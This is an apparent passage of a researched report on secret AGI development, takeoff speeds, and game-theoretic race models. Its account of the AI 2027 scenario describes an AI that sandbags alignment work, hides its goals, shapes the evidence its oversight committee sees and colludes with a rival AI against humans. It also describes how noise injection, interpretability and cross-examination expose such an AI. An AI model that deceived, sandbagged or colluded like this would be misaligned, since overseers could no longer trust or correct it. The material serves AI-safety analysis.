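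Kokotajlo compared competing projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one starts three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens when each project relies only on its own discoveries. If 90% of a project's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally, and the lead in seconds shrinks.

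He decided that the original argument was wrong but kept its claim about how short a decisive lead might be. He thought a slow takeoff could still give one company a decisive advantage if it was doing about 30% of the world's strategically relevant research when the takeoff began. So outsiders can learn little from a company's silence unless they also know its share of that research.

Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not need to fight the US government if it could take control through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery".

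### Superintelligence from a few people and a few chips

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, defends a view much closer to Yudkowsky's original one. He studies the safety of AI that would learn the way the human brain does. He thinks that large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind chatbots, will never become superintelligent, and that someone will eventually discover a far more efficient method.

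His main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes it as a single learning algorithm, repeated with small variations about 100 million times. The design is simple enough to fit in a small genome, and humans have used it without modification to invent farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how it works, so there is at least one very powerful way of learning that AI researchers have not found.

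Byrnes expects the new method to need at most a thousandth of the computing that developers used to train LLMs in 2022. He thinks turning it into superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of research once it does anything impressive. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years. He says AI 2027 assumes millions of person-years for the same step. He expects the method to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in two years or less, and does not rule out that this could happen within a single training run.

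He attributes the short interval to how the two kinds of system learn. LLMs become useful early by imitating what people have written, but after that they have less to imitate. A brain-like system would have to work out almost everything for itself, so most of the difficulty would come before its first impressive result. He compares this to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Making it as good as a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it far better took little more. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would be low after the first impressive result, and takeoff would be fast even without AI systems doing the research.

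Such a project would be very hard to find by looking for chips. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Ten H100 chips, each doing roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, would finish in about 23 days at full speed. The inspectors in Plan A expect to lose track of 15,000 H100-equivalents in every million.

*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* gives a less alarming estimate. A human brain does between 10²³ and 10²⁵ calculations in 30 years of learning, and the essay predicts that AGI will need about as much training as GPT-4. The same ten chips would take between four months and 32 years to do as many calculations as the brain. A small team could manage the low end, but it would need about a thousand H100s to do the high end in four months.

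The most detailed reply to Byrnes is a comment under *Foom & Doom 1*. Like Christiano, the commenter expects a worse version of the new method to come first. Developers would probably combine it with LLMs, let it imitate human work and run it on the largest computers they had. Someone with a much bigger cluster would have automated large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. The commenter also disagrees with Byrnes about the history of Go, saying that programs took many years to improve from weak to strong human play, and that going from skilled human play to play far beyond the best human's would take perhaps 30 to 300 times more computing.

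That commenter sees about a 3% chance that a small team with less than 32 H100e goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI. The estimate covers only part of what Byrnes describes, since he allows up to two years. The commenter also counts the huge investment in AI as evidence against a sudden takeoff, but thinks it lowers the odds only by a factor of about two, so someone who was 90% confident of one should still be 82% confident.

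Much of the disagreement is about whether progress on LLMs predicts progress on the next method. One participant in the discussion of AI 2040 estimated that about 90% of algorithmic improvements depend on large amounts of computing. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes replies that this may well be true of LLMs, because they rely so heavily on data and computing, but would not be true of brain-like AI. Both could be right about LLMs, and nobody can yet measure how brain-like AI would improve because it does not exist.

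An obvious objection to Byrnes is that somebody would have found such a valuable method already. He admits that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but points to wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, which could have been invented years earlier. He also argues that a problem can stay unsolved for a long time and still have a simple answer, and cites the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that was still unproved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. He expects people to find the new method, using LLMs as ordinary research tools, like code editors. If AI systems discover it instead, the companies running the most of them, which have large data centres, will probably have it first.

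Byrnes and Christiano also disagree about how much "free energy" a hidden superintelligence would find when it emerged. Both use the term for opportunities that an AI could exploit to gain power, such as poorly defended computers or profits nobody has taken. The Omegas' earnings on MTurk are an example. Christiano hopes that well-behaved AI systems will use up these opportunities first. Byrnes replies that a much more capable system would find new ones, such as ways to make money that a mediocre AI had missed. He thinks this would be true even if AI advanced in five steps instead of one, because at least one step would be large enough to overwhelm everything before it.

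### A software explosion inside a large company

A company with large data centres could have a hidden takeoff without buying more chips. Its AI systems would improve their own software, and the better software would let the same chips do more research. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the challenges of such rapid progress.

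For progress to accelerate on software alone, research has to pay for itself at an increasing rate. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If the chips stay the same and AI does all the research, doubling efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers the company can run. The condition for an explosion is then:

r > 1

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If r = 2, the second takes about 4.2 months and the third takes three, and doublings keep getting faster until the software approaches some physical limit. If r = 1, every doubling takes six months. If r = 0.5, the second takes a year and the third takes two years, because the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than the research force.

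This calculation assumes that research needs only researchers. In practice, they also have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. If a share w of a project's time goes on experiments that cannot be sped up, and AI makes the rest of the work s times faster, the whole project speeds up by:

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

Even infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace of research if experiments take up half the time, and would speed it up at most tenfold if they take up a tenth. A company with a million AI researchers and a fixed number of chips might therefore have every researcher waiting to run experiments.

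The shortage would not necessarily stop progress, because more efficient software reduces the computing power that many experiments need, and better researchers waste fewer experiments. But if an improvement shows its value only in very large models, the company cannot test it on small ones. The share of AI research that depends on such large tests matters more than the number of researchers. A software explosion would be easier to hide than one that needed new data centres, but the objection about experiments is strongest for a project that will not or cannot get more chips.

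Critics also doubt that AI confined to a data centre could become good at everything. Better AI research might not enable it to cure Alzheimer's disease or run a large company, since both require information from outside. Byrnes thinks a superintelligence could learn an unfamiliar subject such as cryptocurrency in a day, by reading and experimenting with the code. That works for subjects it can study on a computer, but a medical trial has to wait for patients to respond, and a project that runs many trials will have trouble staying secret.

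### How much six hidden months are worth

If a project's capability doubles every d months and outsiders are L months behind, the project is ahead by a factor of:

2^(L/d)

| Capability doubles every | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

If a company always takes six months to test and launch a model, the gap between its internal and public models could grow from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 64.

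Kokotajlo's correction limits this result. If everyone's progress becomes twelve times faster and the company keeps the same number of secret ideas, its rivals catch up in half a month instead of six months. With L = 0.5 and d = 1, the lead is still 1.4 times. The factor of 64 applies only if the lead stays at six months, for example because launches follow a fixed schedule or rivals do not share the speed-up. The public, which waits for launches, is more likely to fall that far behind than a competing laboratory doing similar research.

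In mid-2025, the commenter who replied to Byrnes equated two years of AI progress with about 400 times more "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with software efficiency. That is a doubling every 2.8 months, so six hidden months gave a factor of about 4.5, and progress has sped up since. The commenter expected each tenfold increase to add about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability around the level of the best humans. A factor of 4.5 would then add about 0.8 standard deviations, and a factor of 64 about 2.2, roughly the distance between an average person and someone in the top 2%. An advantage of that size would be very valuable to a company but would not by itself let it defeat everyone else. The commenter also thought it possible that a tenfold increase would by then add four to six standard deviations, in which case a factor of 64 would put the hidden system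 far beyond any human.

### Sudden progress and progress that only looks sudden

Even a slow takeoff can surprise outsiders if they learn about it late. Writers often confuse this with a sudden takeoff, in which the system itself improves very quickly. If a company's models double in capability every month but it releases one only every six months, the public sees a single 64-fold jump where its staff saw six monthly doublings.

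| Account | What the developers see | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | A jump within weeks or hours | A jump |
| Christiano, 2018 | Years of accelerating progress | The same, in products and economic growth |
| Kokotajlo, 2019 | Years of accelerating progress | Much less, once the leading companies go quiet |
| Byrnes, 2025 | Two years of progress at most, perhaps one training run | Little or nothing until superintelligence exists |

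An outsider cannot tell from public releases whether a company has had a breakthrough or has been saving up ordinary improvements. To tell, the outsider would need dated internal results, including results for models the company never released.

Progress can go unnoticed even when nobody is keeping it secret. Byrnes expects the crucial work to come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish their results. Hardly anyone would notice, because the models would look less useful than ordinary chatbots. A law requiring large companies to report on their best systems would not cover this work.

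Such a law could help a great deal in Kokotajlo's scenario, where the developers have years of warning and outsiders do not. It would help much less if superintelligence emerged during one training run, since the developers would have nothing to report until the run finished. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to work out how to control and test brain-like AI while it still seems irrelevant. He sees one way to slow things down afterwards, which is for a single group that is far ahead to keep its algorithms secret and use its lead for careful testing. He expects that to gain months at best. Secrecy would help safety only if the group used the time that way, and outsiders could not check whether it did.

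## Mathematical models of a race: does secrecy between rivals raise or lower the danger?

Rivals of a covert project may take their time over safety if they think nobody is close, or cut corners to catch up if they fear a hidden leader. Two groups of researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to work out which effect is stronger.

### Racing to the Precipice

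Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so they count against it:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score always finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

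A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The value of µ determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If µ is 0.5, a team that takes no precautions beats any team that takes all of them, however skilled the careful team is. If µ is 10, dropping every precaution gains a team only one point, and its rivals may be several points ahead.

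The researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth se to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when:

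se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

Similar reasoning gives the equilibrium when teams know more. In this table, x is a team's own capability and Δ is the gap between the two most capable teams. If a formula gives more than 1, the team chooses 1.

| What each team knows | Safety level with n teams | With two teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | µ/(2e) |
| Only its own | x/(en − e + 1) | x/(1 + e) |
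| Everyone's | Δ/e for the leader | Δ/e for the leader |

### A race between two teams

Take two bitter rivals, with µ = 2 and e = 1. Team A has a capability of 1.6 and Team B has 1.0.

If neither knows any capability, both choose complete safety. Team A wins by 0.6 to 0, and there is no risk of disaster.

If A and B each know only their own capability, A chooses a safety level of 0.8 and B chooses 0.5. A wins by 0.8 to 0.5, with a 20% chance of disaster. B takes more risks because it knows it is probably behind.

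If both know everything, A chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. A would like to be more careful, but if it chose 0.7, its score would be 0.9, and B could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1. B would take that risk because it thinks A's success is as bad as a disaster. A therefore chooses 0.6, the highest safety level at which B can't overtake it even by taking no precautions.

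Knowing everything would have helped if B had been much weaker. With a capability of 0.4, B could not threaten A, so A could choose complete safety. If A knew only its own capability, it would still choose a safety level of 0.8.

The overall risk is an average over all the capabilities the teams might have. When teams know only their own, the winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. When they know everything, the winner's safety equals the gap, up to a maximum of 1. This averages 7/12, which leaves a risk of 5/12. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these results for two teams:

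| µ | Enmity e | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 10 | 1 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, while a leader that also knows its rivals' capabilities takes risks when the race is close. The difference between these two dangers grows with µ. When capabilities are private, a reckless team can win only if every team is weak, but when they are public, the top two teams need only be close together. With µ = 10, public knowledge is therefore about seven times as dangerous as private knowledge.

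The last row shows that secrecy is not always safer. When the teams are less hostile and skill matters less, a weak team that knows only its own capability still takes risks, but a leader who knows the gap between the teams needs only half the lead to be completely safe.

The effect of adding competitors also depends on whether capabilities are public. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from about 10% to 22% if capabilities are public. If they are private, it lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

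### What the result assumes

In the safest column of the table, teams don't know even their own capabilities. A team can't reach that position just by hiding its work from others, so the column doesn't support secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this position in 2013, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. A company that can measure how much its latest model speeds up its research is no longer in that position. For a covert project, the useful comparison is between the columns for private and public capabilities.

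Even then, every team knows how many rivals it has and how capable they might be. In many covert AGI scenarios, one project watches the others while they know nothing about it. Armstrong and colleagues do not analyse this case, but their rules can be applied to it. If team A can see B's capability, and B behaves as if neither could see the other's, the danger depends mostly on whether A, the hidden team, is ahead. With a capability of 1.6 against B's 1.0, A can take every precaution and still win. With the capabilities reversed, A can win only by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, which brings an 80% chance of disaster. Averaged over all capabilities, with µ = 2 and e = 1, the risk is 33%, the same as when neither team can see the other's capability.

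Several other assumptions favour secrecy. Nobody can point out a mistake in another team's work, so information about a project never makes it safer directly. The teams choose once and cannot negotiate. The highest score wins every time, so a leader with a tiny advantage is certain to lose that advantage if a rival is slightly more reckless.

### Adding luck

Research is less predictable than that. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the same rules for a race between two states but let the weaker performer sometimes win. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, then:

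P(state 1 wins) = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state with a lead of 0.4 wins about 60% of the time when m is 1 and about 98% of the time when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Emery-Xu and colleagues agree that states are never worse off when nobody knows any capability than when each knows only its own. They also find that risk usually rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners is more tempting when it is more likely to work. But in their model, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in very decisive races. In their main illustration, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer until decisiveness (m) reaches 6, at which point a lead of 0.4 wins about 92% of the time.

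Luck changes the result because it reduces risk-taking most among closely matched rivals. If two states know they are level, a small cut in safety greatly raises a state's chance of winning when m is high, but barely raises it when m is low. Both states therefore become much more careful as m falls and luck plays a larger part. A weak state that doesn't know its rival's capability has less reason to change its behaviour, so it keeps taking risks with safety.

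The advantage of secrecy in this illustration is also fragile. For the same µ and enmity, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, which assume that luck plays no part in the race, give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are private or public.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is safer early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and secrecy is safer near the end. They use the atomic bomb to show how decisiveness can change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. The Manhattan Project's spending rose to 0.4% of US GDP, and the United States later tested a bomb despite the physicist Edward Teller's earlier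 fear that it might ignite the atmosphere.

Their evidence that secrecy can provoke a race is less convincing. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961, when it discovered its mistake, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. But learning the truth didn't stop the build-up, and the United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. The episode also involved a false boast, whereas states in the model correctly understand the range of capabilities a rival might have.

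South Africa is the paper's example of secrecy preventing a race. It secretly assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, and its rivals did not respond by building their own. That fits the model, but the rivals may have had other reasons for not building weapons.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster, for example by running a dangerous test before the winner finishes. This makes the race riskier whatever the states know, partly because each state benefits less from its own precautions. A covert AGI project could likewise endanger everyone without taking the lead.

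In a related model from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, close races are not always the most dangerous. If two states are very hostile to each other and the weaker one is fairly capable, it may use a risky technology to gain an advantage. Letting it catch up completely can then reduce the risk.

### Openness about what?

In both race models, the information that is secret or shared is a single number, a team's capability. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) distinguishes several things that a project might reveal.

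| What the project reveals | Main effects, according to Bostrom |
|---|---|
| Code and scientific ideas | Progress probably speeds up, and rivals draw closer together |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Safety methods and known risks | Other developers can use the methods and outsiders can improve them |
| Goals, plans and governance | Rivals who expect to share the benefits have less reason to hurry |

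Bostrom worries most about code and scientific ideas. Suppose a leading developer needs six months to install and test controls after the rest of its AI is finished. It can wait without losing its lead if its nearest rival is a year behind, but not if it has published everything and a dozen rivals are a month behind. The same problem arises if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

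Publishing can also improve a small covert project's chance of finishing first, because the project doesn't have to discover everything itself. Bostrom sketches a simple model in which building AI requires several separate ideas. If a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each idea over some period, ten researchers working together have a 65% chance. When five ideas are needed, the group is about 12,000 times more likely than the individual to find them all. If four of the five are already public, the group is only about 6.5 times more likely to find the last one.

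A project might publish now, while AGI is far off, and become secretive as AGI gets close. Bostrom thinks this could bring the early benefits of openness without the later dangers. But a project that can stop publishing at any time has not committed to sharing the benefits of AGI, which is one of the main reasons to want openness.

He is more confident about sharing safety methods, which seems to him "unambiguously good" provided it does not give away too much else. He sees a trade-off in openness about capabilities, and cites the model of Armstrong and colleagues as a reason for caution. He also notes that a government that knows what a project can do will find it easier to take the project over.

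### Hiding from rivals and hiding from overseers

The AI Futures Project's argument that openness gets more people looking for flaws is an old one in online discussions of AI risk. In an earlier version, public access would also let society see what the developers were trying to do, which might make them behave better.

Outsiders who can't see a system can't help make it safer or more powerful, but Bostrom suggests a reason why secrecy would hurt safety more. Developers get clear feedback about what their AI can do, because it either completes a task or fails. They can more easily fool themselves about whether it is safe, so an outside opinion is more useful on that question.

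The argument for transparency is compatible with the race models because they are about different audiences. Armstrong and colleagues ask what happens when rivals learn how capable a team is. The argument for transparency is mostly about people who could find flaws, demand precautions or stop the project, and neither model includes such people.

Adding inspectors to the model would change the results a great deal. If they could make every team choose a safety level of at least 0.8, the risk of disaster could not exceed 20%, whatever the teams knew about one another. The inspectors would have to see each team's precautions, but they would not have to tell its rivals anything.

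Outside oversight conflicts with keeping rivals uninformed when overseers cannot keep a secret. If a company publishes its best model's test results, its competitors see them when the public does. Inspectors may leak, and a government that learns about a project might use it to start racing against another country. Publishing safety methods or letting a few outsiders examine the model in confidence would carry less of this risk than publishing the model's code. But even if nothing leaks, a handful of inspectors would find fewer mistakes than thousands of independent researchers.

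Secrecy can also keep out overseers but fail to keep out rivals, as it did with the Manhattan Project. If a hostile state has already stolen a project's results, hiding them from the public does not make the race less intense. The debate therefore depends a lot on how well a company can keep out spies. Kokotajlo later changed his mind and came to favour openness.

Rivals may need to know more about each other if they want to stop racing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back but only if it believes the other will too, and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. Secrecy makes this belief harder to justify, and an agreement to hold back would need verification. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can interfere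 with building trust, but their model cannot represent this effect.

A model that counts only accidents leaves out the danger that a frightened government will attack a rival's project before it is finished. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) considers whether the ambiguous period before AGI might be more dangerous than the race itself. If so, such a model underestimates the danger of secrecy between rivals.

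### Racing against a rival who may not exist

A team can start cutting corners because it believes it has a rival, even if none exists. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with no competitors would take every precaution. Suppose such a team has a capability of 1 and comes to believe that it has one bitter rival, with µ = 2. If it knows only its own capability, it will cut its safety level from 1 to 0.5, which creates a 50% chance of disaster even though the rival doesn't exist.

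Something similar happened with the atomic bomb. Many Manhattan Project scientists feared that Germany would build one first, but Germany had decided against an all-out effort. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warn that both an actual AI race and talk of one could make conflict more likely or encourage developers to neglect safety. Talk of a race can also start one. If American officials say that China is secretly close to AGI and speed up their own work, Chinese officials have a reason to speed up too, even if the original claim was wrong.

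Claims about covert projects are especially hard to disprove, since a successfully hidden project would leave no evidence. Some of the people who make these claims also have something to gain. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who used the threat of Chinese dominance in an essay against AI safety regulation.

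One reply is that the race is real, and refusing to mention it will not end it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that the rhetoric partly reflects real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing that it wants to lead the world in AI. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, finds this reply reasonable, since the people involved say they are racing and are plainly going fast. But people can compete fiercely for a prize that is not worth winning, and she doubts that going fast is in their own interest.

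The answer depends partly on enmity, meaning how much worse each side thinks a rival's victory would be than its own. A government that would be nearly as happy with a rival's safe AGI as with its own has little reason to risk a disaster to finish first, even if the rival is real and ahead. If it instead thinks the rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, it has nothing to lose by taking that risk. Exaggerating how bad a rival's victory would be can therefore make a race more dangerous, even when everything said about the rival's progress is true.

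## Scenario forecasts and war games: a secret intelligence explosion inside one company

The race models treat each team as a single decision-maker. In a real company, executives, safety researchers and the officials they brief would know different things, and an AI system might hide its goals from all of them. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, traces these differences in knowledge month by month. The story is set at OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems gradually take over its research. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is also fictional.

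The scenario's authors thought 2027 was roughly the most likely single year for AGI. Their median estimates were later, ranging from 2028 to 2035 according to Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Footnotes*.

### Who knows what at OpenBrain

In January 2027, OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2 that triples the pace of the company's research into better algorithms. The company decides not to release it. Kokotajlo and Lifland specify that 200 employees and 50 government officials know what Agent-2 can do. They also place several spies in the project. Of the employees, 140 work on making the models more capable and only ten work on alignment, or giving the models the intended goals.

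Safety researchers have warned for years about AI that can automate AI research, mainly because a company using it internally might move too fast for humans to keep up. OpenBrain cites the same danger as a reason not to inform the public, and so presents its silence as caution. It does inform the White House, which could stop the project, while Congress is too slow, too divided and too poorly informed to do so.

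| 2027 | OpenBrain's best model | White House | China | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Agent-2 | Learns what it can do | Steals a copy | Uses Agent-1 |
| May | Agent-3, better than any human programmer | Has seen an early version | Gets research secrets from its last spy | Still uses Agent-1 |
| July | Agent-3 | Protects OpenBrain from regulation | Still has its spy | Gets Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version |
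| September | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | Has OpenBrain's word that its models are obedient | Has lost its last spy | Has never heard of Agent-4 |
| October | Agent-4 | Hears the case for stopping it | Joins calls for a pause | Reads about it in *The New York Times* |

For much of the year, China, America's main rival, knows more about OpenBrain's models than U.S. allies do, because it still has a spy in the company. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deploying them, but it counts only release to outsiders as deployment, so Britain doesn't learn about Agent-3.

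OpenBrain has Agent-3 by March and releases Agent-3-mini in July, so the public is about four months behind. By June, AI has made the company's overall progress about five times faster, and four months at that speed would equal 20 months of ordinary progress. Agent-4 stays secret for only about a month, but by then OpenBrain is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so that month covers about four years of ordinary research.

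The July release also misleads people. OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI, but uses the term in a weaker sense than this report does. Agent-3-mini is better than the typical OpenBrain employee, but not better than the best humans at everything. Sceptics point out what it still can't do, while the company already uses a stronger model internally.

Secrecy also leaves fewer safety-minded employees to look for problems. In May, new security checks lead OpenBrain to sideline or fire employees who sympathise with AI safety, because it fears they might talk to outsiders. The company can manage without them because AI now does so much of the work.

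The White House knows how powerful the models are but relies on OpenBrain to say whether they are safe. When the president wonders whether the AIs are really on America's side, the company replies that it has tested them extensively and they are fully obedient. The company believes this, but Agent-4 has developed its own goals and plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to OpenBrain's rules.

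Agent-4's overseers find two kinds of evidence against it. When they add random noise to copies of the model, the copies do better on some alignment tasks. Noise should make them worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 has been deliberately doing this work badly. Tools that read the model's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to. Each anomaly could be a false alarm, but together they persuade some researchers to write a memo. Company leaders hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind.

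### The leak and the two votes

In October a whistleblower gives the memo to *The New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which must decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. AI 2027 has two endings, one in which the committee votes 6–4 to continue and one in which it votes 6–4 to slow down.

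In the AI Futures Project's scenario, if the committee continues, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. Leaders ignore further memos from the alignment team. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which is so good at office politics that it controls what evidence reaches the committee. By 2028, only DeepCent's AI understands what Agent-5 is doing, and that AI, which has its own goals, secretly agrees to cooperate with Agent-5 against humans.

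In the AI Futures Project's scenario, if the committee slows down, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, increasing its alignment expertise fivefold. They isolate copies of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each one the same questions about its earlier research. The copies contradict one another because they cannot coordinate a cover story. These contradictions convince OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

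The public learns about Agent-4 in both endings, so the leak alone is not enough to prevent disaster. In the slowdown ending, public pressure helps bring about the vote to slow down, but Agent-4's lies are discovered because people with the right skills get access to the model and time to question it. This illustrates the case for outside scrutiny but is not independent evidence for it, because the scenario's writers decided that the questioning would work. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the slowdown ending was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point.

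### Why Kokotajlo opposes secret development

Kokotajlo makes the argument without a story in the essay on training AGI in secret, which he drafted about a year before the AI Futures Project published it. It has five main steps:

1. There is a good chance that a company will build AGI before 2030.
2. Its leaders will want to keep it secret for months, and will probably be able to.
3. Only a few dozen people will then be responsible for judging whether it is safe.
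4. A group that small is likely to miss or dismiss a dangerous flaw.
5. If the AGI has no such flaw, the few people who control it will have unprecedented power.

The second step is that the company's leaders will want to keep the AGI secret because they fear a public backlash and faster competition. They may also fear that the government will shut them down, as the heads of the Manhattan Project feared that Congress would cut their funding. Meanwhile, the company will use its AGI to build stronger systems, so each month of secrecy will make the eventual announcement more alarming.

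The third step follows from the second because every outside expert is another person who might leak. The White House would hesitate to invite many of them, and the president could not evaluate the technical arguments alone, so a few executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. For example, they might have to decide whether to spend months retraining a system so that people could monitor its thoughts, even though this would make it less capable.

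Kokotajlo supports the fourth step by distinguishing ordinary flaws from flaws that make a system try to stop people from noticing and fixing them. Developers can find and fix many ordinary flaws. But if a system is more capable than its developers and can access everything they can, a single flaw of the second kind could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo expects arguments inside an AGI project as serious as the one about whether an atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. He thinks these arguments will rely less on calculation and more on guesswork, because nobody has laws for predicting what goals a given kind of training will produce.

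He thinks the most likely result is an AGI that its makers wrongly believe is aligned. He also gives rough probabilities for different kinds of misalignment, but they total 95% and do not match his own list of types, so they add little to that judgement.

The fifth step covers the case in which the developers succeed. They could tell an obedient AGI to help them take over the US government. They might also start smaller, by asking it how to avoid standing trial for reckless decisions they had made earlier.

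A reader who is optimistic about alignment therefore can't avoid the conclusion by rejecting the fourth step, because the fifth then applies. The second and third steps are weaker, since they are predictions about how companies and governments will behave. A critic could also accept all five steps and argue that openness would be worse.

### His change of mind

Kokotajlo used to give that reply. He thought openness would cause an intense race, and that someone would win it by neglecting safety or by using AGI aggressively to seize power. He gives three reasons for changing his mind.

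Kokotajlo now thinks rivals are already racing about as fast as they can, whether or not anyone announces a milestone. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, news about rivals cannot make a team more reckless if it already takes no precautions. Kokotajlo adds that a serious slowdown would need international coordination. His group later proposed such a slowdown, and Axios quotes his colleague Thomas Larsen's hope of spreading development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

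He had also thought of openness as a single scale, from total secrecy to publishing the model itself. He now favours something in between. The public would know what the best systems can do. Outside scientists could study them and criticise the company's safety arguments, but terrorists could not download them. His detailed proposals would turn this into reporting duties for companies.

Lastly, he had not taken concentration of power seriously enough. He used to think the best protection against bad people with AGI was for good people to build it first. He now expects events to be so chaotic that even good people would be tempted to abuse their power.

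AI 2027 raises doubts about the first reason. Countries that are already doing research as fast as they can may still have other ways to respond to bad news. When Chinese leaders in the story realise how fast OpenBrain is moving, some of them urge action against Taiwan, while the Pentagon plans attacks on Chinese data centres. China also would not always know what was happening. American wiretaps catch its last spy in August, and after that a public announcement would tell Beijing things it might not otherwise learn. Kokotajlo says he is not confident in his new view, though he is more confident in it than in any particular policy.

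### Could a company keep the secret?

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay, examines the second step of Kokotajlo's argument more closely. It concludes that a secret intelligence explosion inside a company is somewhat unlikely but plausible enough to worry about.

Its main argument is that AI workers make secrecy easier to maintain. The essay describes a hypothetical researcher on a secret military project in North Korea who cannot leave the site, whose every conversation is monitored and who suspects that the news is fake. Few employers could treat people like this, and those who did would lose a lot of productivity. AI workers already work under similar conditions. They cannot go home, and the company can record everything they do and erase their memories. A very small team of scientists might direct thousands of them, so many fewer people would need to know about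 the project.

The argument assumes that the AI workers do what the company wants. The essay concedes in a footnote that recording everything inside a model is different from understanding it. AI workers that can keep the company's secrets might also be able to hide things from it, as Agent-4 does.

The essay lists five objections to its own view. One, which Kokotajlo also grants, is that a company may need customers to train its best models. Another is that foreign spies would probably find out, so governments would have less reason to insist on secrecy. A company might still want to hide its progress from its own government, for example to avoid nationalisation.

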